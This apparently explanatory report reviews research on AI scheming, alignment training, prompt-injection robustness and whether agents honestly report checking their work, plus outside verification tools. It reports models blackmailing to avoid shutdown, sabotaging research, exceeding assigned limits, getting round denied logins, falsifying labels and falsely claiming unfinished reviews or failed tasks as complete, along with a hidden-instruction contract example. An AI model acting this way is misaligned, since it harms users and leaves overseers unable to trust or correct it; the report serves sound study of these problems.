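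OpenAI also warned that rare but serious failures remained, and that the trained models were more likely to recognise a test. Recognising a test by itself reduces covert behaviour, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use. Training against scheming has its own difficulty, because a model that no longer visibly deceives may have stopped deceiving or may have learned to hide it better, and the two look the same from the outside. The researchers tried to tell them apart by reading the models' written reasoning. That method works only if the reasoning is accurate and complete, and OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

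### What carried over to new situations

Anthropic had the same problem with its own models. In tests from 2025, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down, even though they had been through safety training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the good behaviour learned in training had not reliably carried over to these tests, because nearly all of the training consisted of conversations and the tests had the models act using tools.

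The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas where it could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts of training text are in tokens, the word pieces that a model processes.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
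| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Showing the model examples of good behaviour in situations nearly identical to the test barely helped, but adding the reasons for that behaviour made a large difference. The most efficient data was also the least similar to the test, and consisted of conversations in which a person describes a difficult choice and Claude gives thoughtful advice in line with its constitution. These conversations involved no tools and no threat to the AI.

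This advice data also provides the best evidence for self-revision. Claude drafted each answer, then reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote its answer to fit. When the researchers left out the final rewrite, the misbehaviour rate in the tests was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that critiques added little for large models, but they dropped only the written criticism and kept the revision, so their finding does not contradict this one. In both experiments, the revised answers made the training data useful.

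Kutasov and colleagues found that, of the two models that reached 1 percent, the one trained on advice did better on a broader automated assessment. Training on near-copies of the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate measures. The researchers call this risky because it makes the remaining problem harder to detect. Anthropic had used this kind of training on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. A buyer who sees a zero in a system card would therefore want to know whether the developer had trained the model on similar cases.

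Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving admirably, also helped. In one experiment they reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate run on a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But a model can learn about Claude's character without fully adopting it. In one sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even the newer Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Many businesses give the assistants they build on Claude their own names. The sabotage experiment doesn't show that renaming a current model makes it less safe, but that would be easy to test.

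Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 scored zero on these dilemmas, and Kutasov and colleagues state that this is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations". They say they can't rule out harmful actions that their tests would miss, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating.

By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, took a less hopeful general view. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. His post sets out research priorities and isn't a new experiment,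 so it doesn't overturn the May results. The two are reasonably consistent, because some kinds of training carry over much better than others and developers can't yet predict which will.

### Why Astra resists attacks

OpenAI's newest figures show a large improvement in robustness to jailbreaks and prompt injections, but it is hard to tell what caused it. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads while working. For instance, a supplier could put invisible text in a contract to tell the customer's AI agent to confirm the renewal.

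| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Resisted hidden instructions, OpenAI's own test | 96.23% | 99.79% |
| Hidden instructions succeeded within 15 attempts, Gray Swan's test | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The jailbreak figures come from OpenAI's account of Astra's development, and the rest from the system card. In the card, OpenAI explains that it built its fixed collection of jailbreaks to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on it. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise the opponents it trained against, OpenAI took half the attacks from a program not used in training. It also tested Astra against attackers that adapt to its replies over several turns, and Astra again did better than its predecessors.

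On OpenAI's own injection test, the failure rate fell eighteenfold, from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, but an attacker who can keep trying still has a fair chance of succeeding. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 19 percent (1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, but repetition still matters. When Gray Swan, an outside security company, tested Astra with 1,810 selected attacks, the model failed within 15 attempts in 8.5 percent of cases, even with its safeguards on.

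OpenAI credits these gains mainly to adversarial training. An automated attacker called GPT-Red searches for attack instructions that work, and OpenAI trains the model to resist them while still doing its legitimate task. This is adversarial testing more than self-criticism, because a separate system finds the model's faults. OpenAI also trained Astra to reason about the company's published rules, the Model Spec, and made changes throughout training, from the initial text to the way answers are graded during reinforcement learning. Since Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in all these ways, comparing the two can't show how much each change contributed.

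Other results in the card show how a model can reason about a rule and still break it. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated security challenges, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. The institute examined a set of runs likely to provoke this. Astra mentioned the limits of its assignment in its reasoning in every one of these runs, but often went on to exceed them. It frequently tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes carried on after receiving only an automated reply. Astra also often suspected that the setting was simulated, which may have affected its behaviour. Someone who read only the reasoning about the rules could easily have concluded that the model was obeying them.

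In a less dramatic test, built after Astra's training was complete, the model ran into ordinary workplace barriers such as a denied login. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. This is good evidence that the improvement extends to new situations, but Astra still failed to respect the restriction in almost one run in five. The tasks were mostly low-stakes, and the test ran without the protections that customers normally have.

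### The developers' case

Anthropic and OpenAI can fairly reply that they have never presented this training as proof that a model is safe. They can point to measured reductions in misbehaviour, several of them on tests unlike the training. Covert actions by o3 fell from 13 to 0.4 percent, and Claude's misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas fell from 22 to about 1 percent. A customer choosing between an older model and a newer one has good reason to prefer the one with the lower rates, even without knowing which part of the training caused the reduction.

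Written principles have another advantage, which Bai and colleagues stressed from the start. When a developer trains a model on tens of thousands of human verdicts, nobody can read them all and summarise them. Outsiders can read a constitution, object to it, and compare it with what the model does. Bai and colleagues picked their 16 principles for research, in what they called an ad hoc way. Claude's current constitution is 20,000 words long, and Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss how Anthropic uses it in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A long public document gives critics far more to hold the company to, but it also leaves more room for disagreement about what a passage requires in a particular case. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

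The companies also don't rely on training alone. OpenAI combines Astra's refusals with programs that screen for misuse, later detection of abuse, and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. These layers can help a great deal. If 8.5 percent of jailbreaks get past the model and a filter misses a tenth of those, only 0.85 percent get through both. But if the disguises that get past the model also tend to get past the filter, and it misses half of them, 4.25 percent get through. As with votes among several models, the benefit depends on how often the layers fail together. A seller would have to measure that on the complete product.

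Anthropic doesn't seem to consider its training sufficient either. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up with their development.

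## Can an agent be believed when it says it checked its work?

An agent that says it checked its work has nearly always checked something, and checking often improves the result. But on hard tasks a passed check is weak evidence that the work is right, and agents also report reviews they never finished. These are separate faults. An agent may truthfully report that its calendar entry matches its summary of the contract when both give the wrong date, in which case the check missed the error. If the agent says it read the whole contract but opened only half the pages, its report is false even if the date is right.

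### How an agent tests its work

An agent can check its work by running it, while a model that only rereads its answer has to rely on its own judgment. In one example from *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, the model GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in the proof assistant Coq. It filled in the missing steps and ran Coq's compiler, which rejected line 13. From the error message, it worked out that it had applied an assumption in the wrong direction. It rewrote the step, compiled the proof again without errors, saw that the output file existed and reported that the task was complete.

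The compiler was an unusually good check here because the task was to produce a proof that the compiler accepts. In most tasks the agent has to invent the test. Another agent in the same paper wrote a script that waits for a database to start. Before finishing, it tried the script on an address that included a port number and found that the script misread it. The agent found the fault only because it thought to try such an address.

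### Ten agents on command-line tasks

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, a paper by researchers at Northeastern University, Ant Group and the University of Maryland, measures how often agents reach the right verdict when they check their own work. The researchers ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark of work done by typing commands. Agents often keep changing their work after a check, so the final result doesn't show whether the check was right. Three LLM judges therefore read the record of each run and marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the commands up to that point on a fresh machine and ran the benchmark's official test.

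The agents checked 99.5 percent of their first complete solutions, although their standing instructions didn't tell them to. When a check signalled an error, the solution was wrong 92.7 percent of the time. But the checks caught only 61.4 percent of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.4 percent of the errors they caught. Of the solutions that passed the agents' checks, 51.5 percent were right.

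The agents' work after their first complete solution nevertheless raised average success from 31.9 percent to 57.3 percent. All ten models improved, by between 14.6 and 36.5 points.

The table shows four of the models and the average of all ten, in percent.

| Model | First solution right | Final result right | Wrong solutions caught | Caught errors repaired | Right when the check passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
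| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 78.7 | 49.6 | 75.5 | 64.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 77.5 | 57.8 | 71.2 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 67.9 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 26.6 | 69.8 | 23.7 | 29.8 |
| Average of ten | 31.9 | 57.3 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 51.5 |

The small Qwen model caught a larger share of its wrong solutions than GPT-5.5 did, probably because many of the Qwen model's mistakes were obvious. GPT-5.5 made fewer mistakes and missed half of them, but it repaired three quarters of those it caught. Across the ten models, repair rate and final success had a correlation of 0.98. This is partly because every repaired solution counts as a success and more capable models tend to do better on both measures.

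The detection rate describes only the first round of checks. The published rates imply that errors the agents caught in that round and then repaired account for about 19 of the 25 points gained. The agents must also have fixed solutions that passed at first, so the whole process catches more than 61 percent of errors. For the same reason, the 51.5 percent figure is not the share of final reports that are right. The judges' labels also contain mistakes. On 20 records that people had reviewed, the three judges agreed with the corrected labels 77 to 87 percent of the time.

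Developers can train models to check their work better. In one study, researchers had a small model produce a solution and a stronger model check and repair it, then trained the small model on those checks and repairs. This raised the success rates of three Qwen models by 9.7 to 16.9 points. Training them on solutions produced entirely by the stronger model raised the rates by only 1.1 to 8.6 points, perhaps because a small model needs training on the kinds of mistakes it makes.

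### What a passed check is worth

The value of a passed check depends on how often the work is right before it is checked. In the study, about 90 percent of the right solutions passed, and so did about 39 percent of the wrong ones. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 solutions to hard tasks and gets 300 right. At those rates, its checks pass about 270 of the right solutions and 273 of the 700 wrong ones, so a solution that passed has about a 50 percent chance of being right.

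Now suppose the agent gets 900 out of 1,000 right because the tasks are easier. The same checks pass 810 right solutions and 39 wrong ones, and a solution that passed is right about 95 percent of the time. The agent may write "all tests pass" in both cases. A short formula covers both:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of right solutions that pass ÷ share of wrong solutions that pass)

Here the last term is 90 ÷ 39, or about 2.3, so a pass slightly more than doubles the odds that the work is right, whatever they were before. For 95 percent of its passed solutions to be right, the agent with 300 right solutions would need checks that catch about 98 percent of errors instead of 61 percent.

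The 95 percent figure for easier work assumes that the checks would still catch 61 percent of errors there, which the researchers didn't test. The few errors on easier tasks might be subtle. If the checks caught none of them, a passed solution would be right about 89 percent of the time, slightly less often than the agent's solutions in general, because the checks also reject some good work. Either way, a buyer's confidence would come mostly from the agent being good at the task rather than from the check.

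The table fits this. When GPT-5.5 passes its own solution, that solution is more likely to be right than one the average agent passes. This is because GPT-5.5 gets more solutions right to begin with, even though its checks miss a larger share of its errors than the average agent's do.

### Testing the wrong thing

An agent can run a serious test and still learn little about the task it was given. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had five models install the software behind published research papers on blank machines, so that a chosen experiment from each paper would run. Across 51 tasks, the models failed in 181 of 255 attempts. In 102 of those failures, the agent chose to stop before it ran out of time or steps. In 60 of the 102, the agent recorded success in its notes, and in another 32 it recorded partial success.

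One of the tasks was to install AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models that takes little compute. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the AdaLoRA library, ran it on a toy model without problems and recorded success. When Wang and colleagues ran the AdaLoRA paper's experiment, it crashed because another library was missing. The agent's report of its test was accurate, but the test didn't use the missing library.

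Even the three most successful models, GPT-5.3-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, stopped early in 32 of their failures. In all 32, they had tested the real software first, but they tested the wrong target, tested too lightly, or left out a requirement of the task. The two weaker models sometimes only imported a library or displayed a help page.

A buyer could try to screen out such cases by asking how confident the agent is. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried this on 100 difficult programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. After one agent changed the code, a second agent using the same model inspected the change and estimated the chance that it was right.

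| Model | Average estimate | Actually right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates barely separated good work from bad. Given one right change and one wrong one, the models rated the right one higher only 51 to 58 percent of the time. This is a larger problem than overconfidence, which would be easy to correct by, for instance, subtracting 38 points from every GPT estimate. The inspecting agents could read the code but not run it, so their work was closer to proofreading than to the testing described above.

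Kaddour and colleagues also told the inspecting agents to look for bugs instead of asking them whether the change was correct, which cut the overconfidence by up to 15 points. In one case, an agent had made a one-line fix so that a library catalogue would display a certain identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave the fix an 85 percent chance of being right. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later step would still drop the identifier and gave it 25 percent, and the fix did fail. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates for right and wrong changes about equally, so its scores were lower but no better at telling the two apart. The other two models also seemed to get better at telling them apart, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure.

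### Reports of work that never happened

In the examples so far, the agents ran the checks they reported. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents report work they didn't do. In each of five assignments, agents had to review between 100 and 519 files and write a one-page brief. The assignments included a security audit of a billing service and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. The researchers had planted one to four serious defects in each set of files.

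The researchers tested eight commercial models in the command-line products that their makers sell, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each commercial model could hold all the files in its working memory at once, and nothing stopped the agents from opening them. A file counted as opened if even one line found only in that file reached the agent, including through a search. The instructions asked the agent to explain how it had chosen what to review, which gave it an obvious place to say that it had skipped something.

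The agent left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete reviews, it either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the unopened files.

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
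| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. Whether an agent caught a defect depended largely on whether it had received the lines that revealed it, not on the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2 percent of the time when they had received all of those lines, and hardly ever otherwise. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more defects, but their readers knew that somebody still had to check the rest.

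The models misled in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 left files unopened, it admitted this 41 percent of the time and otherwise claimed a complete review. Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually didn't mention the unopened files. GPT-5.6 Sol either made a false claim or didn't mention the unopened files in 95 percent of its incomplete reviews.

An agent can open a file without checking what is in it. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off a single proof that contained a faulty step. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model had restated the faulty step in its correct, familiar form without mentioning the change. It also reported that every step came with a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without one. The model seems to have recognised a well-known argument and described that instead of the proof it was given. An agent could make the same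 mistake with a contract whose notice clause looks standard but has an unusual date.

In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required agents to divide the work among helper agents or forbade it. Agents with helpers opened an average of 97.3 percent of the files, against 86.9 percent for those without, and reported 69.6 percent of the planted defects, against 49.9 percent. Of the reviews that were still incomplete, a larger share were misleading, 93.8 percent against 80.7. Smyth and colleagues conclude that helpers don't improve honesty, which is right for incomplete reviews. But far fewer reviews were incomplete with helpers, so misleading reports fell from 46 percent of all runs to about 31 percent. A customer who can't tell which reviews are incomplete would care more about this overall rate.

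These rates don't apply to agents in general. The study used only five assignments, which the researchers made long and scattered because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the assignments mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results for Anthropic's models worse. A review of 519 files counts as incomplete if the agent skips even one. But false claims were about as common when agents had read less than a tenth of the material as when they had read nearly all of it.

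### Saying that it worked when it didn't

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked at a related problem in customer service tests, where an agent changes bookings or arranges refunds for a simulated customer and a program checks whether the company's database contains what it should. When agents failed, they told the customer that the matter was settled in 45 percent of airline cases and 47 percent of retail cases. Agents failed about one task in five, so in roughly one conversation in ten the agent said a failed task was settled.

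A pattern-matching program picked out these cases from the wording of the agent's last message. They therefore include both agents that reported work they never did and agents that did something but got it wrong, such as refunding the wrong amount.

When agents failed at telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the account or device, they claimed success only 3 percent of the time. This may mean that agents make fewer false claims when somebody else can check, but telecom tasks differ from refunds in other ways, and there were only 15 such claims. On another benchmark, AppWorld, agents that reported their own results marked 75.8 percent of their failures as successes. Those agents used models as old as GPT-4o.

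Language models were poor at spotting these false claims. When given a false claim of success and a true one, no LLM judge that Advani tried picked the false one more than 65 percent of the time, even when it also had the correct solution. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as true. A much simpler program, trained to recognise word patterns in earlier failures, picked the false claim about 83 percent of the time. When it flagged the most suspicious tenth of conversations, it found 72 percent of the false claims, while the best LLM judge found 13 percent. Half of the program's flags were false alarms, so it is a way of choosing which conversations a person should read.

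### What the developers report

Developers test for this themselves and report large improvements. In OpenAI's coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol misled users four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also tested the models on questions that called for a web search, without giving them a working search tool. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to say it couldn't search ten times as often as Astra.

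OpenAI left out the instructions its products normally include to discourage such behaviour, so customers of those products may see less of it from either model. Its written account of both tests gives only ratios, so customers can't tell from it how often to expect a false report.

In OpenAI's simulation of its own programming work, Astra received about 57 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, even after OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned that it might be in a test. Astra's reasoning mentioned this possibility in 9.6 percent of tasks, against 2.8 percent for Sol. The result is good evidence that stated suspicion doesn't account for the difference, though unstated awareness of being tested could still explain some of it. Most serious flags concern unauthorised actions, but milder flags for deception and concealed uncertainty also became less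 common.

Apollo Research found an even larger difference when it gave the models a simulated data-labeling research task. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. But Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or held back a correction when Apollo questioned it afterwards. Asking an agent whether it really did what it claimed is therefore not a dependable way to find out.

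According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system cards for the Claude 5 models. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can repeat its helper agents' claims to users without verifying them. This makes the experiment with helpers more relevant, because an agent that delegates a review may know only what its helpers told it.

Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and the other independent studies of how agents check and report their work tested neither Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2. The most recent models in OverclaimBench include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and those in the command-line study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The newest agents may well report their work more honestly, and OpenAI's results are a good reason to expect it.

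In 2025, OpenAI found that its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, and blamed graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It reported reducing the problem by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, yet misled the reader in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews. A model that learns to admit that a task is impossible may not learn to admit that it left a tedious but possible one unfinished. Outsiders could run OverclaimBench on Astra to find out whether it has learned to admit unfinished work.

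### Measuring before claiming

Some false reports come from missing information, so better training isn't the only remedy. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) describes a payment request that takes effect, but whose reply gets lost. The agent receives only a timeout, so it cannot determine whether the payment went through, however well it reasons. If it tries again, the customer may pay twice. In tests with three models, giving agents a way to verify the result reduced wrong final claims by 27.8 percentage points, although the benefit varied widely between models.

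Software can also refuse to accept an agent's claim until the agent has seen the evidence. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) tested such a rule in mechanical design in *Done Is Not Correct*. Four models wrote code for parts such as flanges and brackets from written specifications. Each model attempted each of 13 tasks three times, making 156 attempts for each way of working. The researchers were most interested in what they call silent failures, where the agent says "done" and the part looks fine on screen, but a hole is in the wrong place or a dimension is off.

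When the models wrote the code in one go, they claimed completion in 153 of 156 attempts, but only 98 of those 153 produced the right part. In another 33, the code produced no valid part, which an engineer would notice at once. The remaining 22, or 14.1 percent of all attempts, were silent failures, where the part was valid but wrong.

The researchers then had design software measure each part and send the measurements to the agent, which could revise its code and try again. They didn't tell the agent whether it had passed, so it had to compare the measurements with the specification itself. They also didn't accept "done" until the agent had received measurements of its final version. Silent failures fell to 5, or 3.2 percent. The agents claimed completion in only 126 attempts, and 121 of those parts were right, compared with 100 good parts before.

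To separate the effect of the rule from that of the measurements, Rodrigues and colleagues ran the same models with the same measurements but without the rule, so the models could say "done" about code they had changed and not yet measured. There were 14 silent failures without the rule and 5 with it, a difference that could just about be due to chance. The effect on claims in general is much clearer, with 67.6 percent correct without the rule and 96 percent with it. For two of the models, the runs without the rule took place three months later than the others, which makes the comparison a little less clean.

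The rule nearly eliminated silent failures in this experiment. Three of the five that remained were on the L-bracket task, whose specification could be read two ways. Excluding that task, silent failures fell from 16 to 2 in 144 attempts. The experiment covered only 13 tasks, though, so the rate on other parts could be quite different. The agents also had to read about thirteen times as much text, and the method requires a way to measure the finished work exactly.

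The rule makes an agent look at the evidence before it claims to be finished, but can't make the agent act on that evidence. In one of the last two failures, DeepSeek V3.2 had to make a bushing, a metal sleeve, with a hole 30 millimetres long. It made the hole 15 millimetres long and received a correct measurement of it. In its final message, it noted that the hole was half the required length and then reported that the part was done.

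## What is gained when the check comes from outside the model?

An outside check can catch mistakes that a model would repeat if it reread its own work. The meaning of a passing result depends on what the checker compares the work with. It may show that a sentence agrees with a document, that a claim follows from written rules, or only that another model found no fault. The products below use language models in these checks, and those models can also make mistakes, such as misreading a contract.

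### Correction: comparing an answer with its sources

Microsoft introduced Correction in September 2024 as part of Azure AI Content Safety, a service that screens the output of AI applications. *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes how it works. The developer connects the application to source documents. A detector marks any passage in an answer that the documents don't support, and a generative model compares that passage with the source. If the passage is unrelated to the source, the system may delete it. Otherwise the model rewrites it to match, and the user sees only the new version.

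The detector is also a language model. Microsoft trained it to decide whether a source supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither, because developers who asked a general-purpose model were missing too many unsupported claims.

In the contract example, the detector would compare "the last day for notice is 31 December" with clause 14 and should find a contradiction. The generative model would then change the date to 30 September. This is better than having the generative model reread its own summary, because the detector didn't write the summary and only has to check whether it contradicts the contract, but both models still have to interpret clause 14 correctly.

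Even a perfect comparison shows only that the answer agrees with the source. Microsoft's documentation page *Groundedness detection* gives the example of a summary that calls a patient Kevin when the source calls her Jane. The correction feature changes the name to Jane. If the source were wrong and the summary right, the feature would make the same change and introduce an error.

In another of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate, and the application answers 5 percent. The source gives a rate of 4.5 percent "as of July 2024". Correction changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%", leaving out the date. Microsoft doesn't mention that a customer who reads this two years later would get an answer that matches the source but may be badly out of date. It tells developers to keep their sources accurate and current, which makes the developer responsible for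 whether the answer is true.

Correction can also remove true statements. If a summary of a contract correctly adds that courts sometimes accept late notice, the system may delete that sentence because the contract doesn't mention courts.

The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* raised the main objection at the launch, warning that removing 99 percent of the targeted inconsistencies does not make 99 percent of the output error-free. It reported that, in the best cases, only 0.1 to 1 percent of those inconsistencies remained after correction. Suppose 1,000 summaries contain 100 errors, of which 60 contradict the contract and 40 repeat a clause that the parties have since changed. Removing 99 percent of the contradictions still leaves about 41 errors.

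The Decoder also expected critics to argue that using generative AI to repair generative AI leaves the underlying problem in place and could create a false sense of safety. The first objection is fairly weak, because a filter can spare customers many errors without fixing their cause. The second is stronger, and Microsoft's own wording supports it. At the launch, the company said that fear of hallucinations had held back AI in medicine and that Correction "helps to unblock these applications". Its documentation says developers can use groundedness detection on summaries of medical news, "guaranteeing that readers obtain accurate and reliable medical information". The mechanism can't guarantee that, since the news article may be wrong. A few lines later, Microsoft makes the more defensible claim that checking medical answers reduces the risk of errors.

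In May 2026, 20 months after the launch, Microsoft still labelled the correction feature a preview. The service handles only summaries and answers to questions, limits the length of the text, and is available only in certain regions. It officially supports only English but doesn't reject other languages, so a company could submit a summary of a German lease and get back a verdict that looks as reliable as any other.

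### Automated Reasoning checks: proving that a claim follows from rules

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks use a mathematical solver to test an answer against a company's rules. The checks depend on two translations, both done by language models. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the models first turn a document the customer uploads, such as a leave policy, into logical rules and a list of variables. They then translate each answer the application produces into the same variables.

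Suppose the company in the running example uploads its contract, and the models extract this rule from clause 14:

notice date > 30 September 2027 → contract renews

An assistant then tells an employee that notice on 15 November will end the contract. The translated answer is:

notice date = 15 November 2027, and contract does not renew

The solver finds that the rule and the answer cannot both hold, so the product reports "INVALID". This is much stronger than an LLM judge's assessment that the answer looks wrong, because anyone who accepts the rule and the translation has to accept the verdict.

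But the proof doesn't cover the translations. If the models misread clause 14 and wrote 31 December into the rule, the solver would correctly prove that the bad advice was valid. The translation would be wrong in a subtler way if it used the day the company posted a notice but clause 14 counted the day the notice arrived.

AWS offers ways to catch such mistakes. It generates a report linking each rule to its source text, scenarios for testing the rules, and sample questions and answers for testing the translations. Checking the rules is especially worthwhile because the company has to do it only once, and every later answer benefits. Each answer needs a new translation, so nobody can check all the translations in advance.

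A "VALID" result also covers only what the policy's variables capture. In AWS's example, a student says he can hand in his homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The checks might accept this if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine. Similarly, a contract policy with a variable for the date but none for the sender would accept a notice from someone without authority to end the contract.

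The best-known figure for the product comes from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), which advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" along with "provable assurance". AWS still used the figure in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). It describes how well the product detects correct answers, not what share of a customer's answers will be right, and "up to" makes it a best result rather than a typical one.

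The wording also doesn't make clear which rate AWS measured. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right and the product recognises 99 percent of those, it passes 891 right answers. It could also pass half of the 100 wrong ones, and then about 5 percent of the passed answers would be wrong. If AWS means that 99 percent of passed answers are right, only 1 percent would be wrong. A buyer deciding whether to show passed answers without review needs to know which rate AWS means.

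A properly working solver doesn't prove false conclusions, so the missing 1% presumably comes from the steps around it, chiefly translation. "Provable" therefore describes the solver, while "99%" describes the whole product. When AWS first offered the checks as a preview, it advertised them as a way to "mathematically validate the accuracy of responses", but the solver validates a translation of each response rather than the response itself.

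The checks return a finding but don't block anything, so the developer's software has to decide whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information. AWS supports the checks only in US English and warns that the solver may fail on exponents and irrational numbers. It recommends them for mortgage approvals, among other things, so a lender would want to know how they handle the exponents in compound interest.

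### Critique: asking another company's model

Many tasks have no source document or set of rules that settles the answer. A market analysis can cite its sources accurately and still leave out the most important competitor. Microsoft's Critique, which gauravanand announced in March 2026 for the Researcher agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, uses a second model to review this kind of work.

Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude* quotes Microsoft's description, "GPT drafts, Claude reviews". GPT plans the research, searches for material and writes a report. Claude then checks the quality of the sources, whether the report covers the whole request, and whether each important claim has a precise citation, and writes an improved version. Microsoft says it doesn't want the reviewer to become a second author, but because Claude rewrites the report, it may add mistakes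 of its own.

Microsoft tested Critique on the benchmark from *DRACO* (2026), which has 100 research tasks based on requests to Perplexity, an AI search company whose researchers helped build the benchmark. An LLM judge grades each report against criteria written for the task. Microsoft told Petri that Researcher "now scores 13.8% higher" and called DRACO the industry standard, although the benchmark was less than two months old. The quotation doesn't make clear what the score is higher than.

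The announcement does, and it contains two quite different comparisons.

| What Microsoft compared with Critique | Measure | Critique's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research, published score | Overall score | 7.0 |
| Researcher with a single model | Breadth and depth | 3.33 |
| Researcher with a single model | Presentation | 3.04 |
| Researcher with a single model | Factual accuracy | 2.58 |

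The advertised 13.88 percent is Microsoft's 7.0-point lead over Perplexity in relative terms, which implies overall scores of about 57.4 for Microsoft and 50.4 for Perplexity. The lead is probably real, since Microsoft gives a standard error of 1.9 points, for a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 11 points. But Perplexity's product used a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, and its own search system, so the comparison can show that Microsoft's whole product scored better but not that the reviewer made the difference.

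The comparison with single-model Researcher is better evidence of the reviewer's effect. If the overall score is a weighted average of the scores on DRACO's separate measures, the reviewer raised it by at most 3.33 points, so more than half of the lead over Perplexity would have existed without Critique. Factual accuracy, which people would most expect a fact-checking reviewer to improve, gained less than breadth and presentation did.

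Microsoft ran each task five times and reports that chance would produce gains this large less than once in 10,000 comparisons. In two of the ten subject areas, academic questions and searches for obscure facts, the improvement could easily have been due to chance. Results in those areas varied a lot, so they don't show that Critique is useless there, but a buyer who mainly wants obscure facts has less reason to pay for it.

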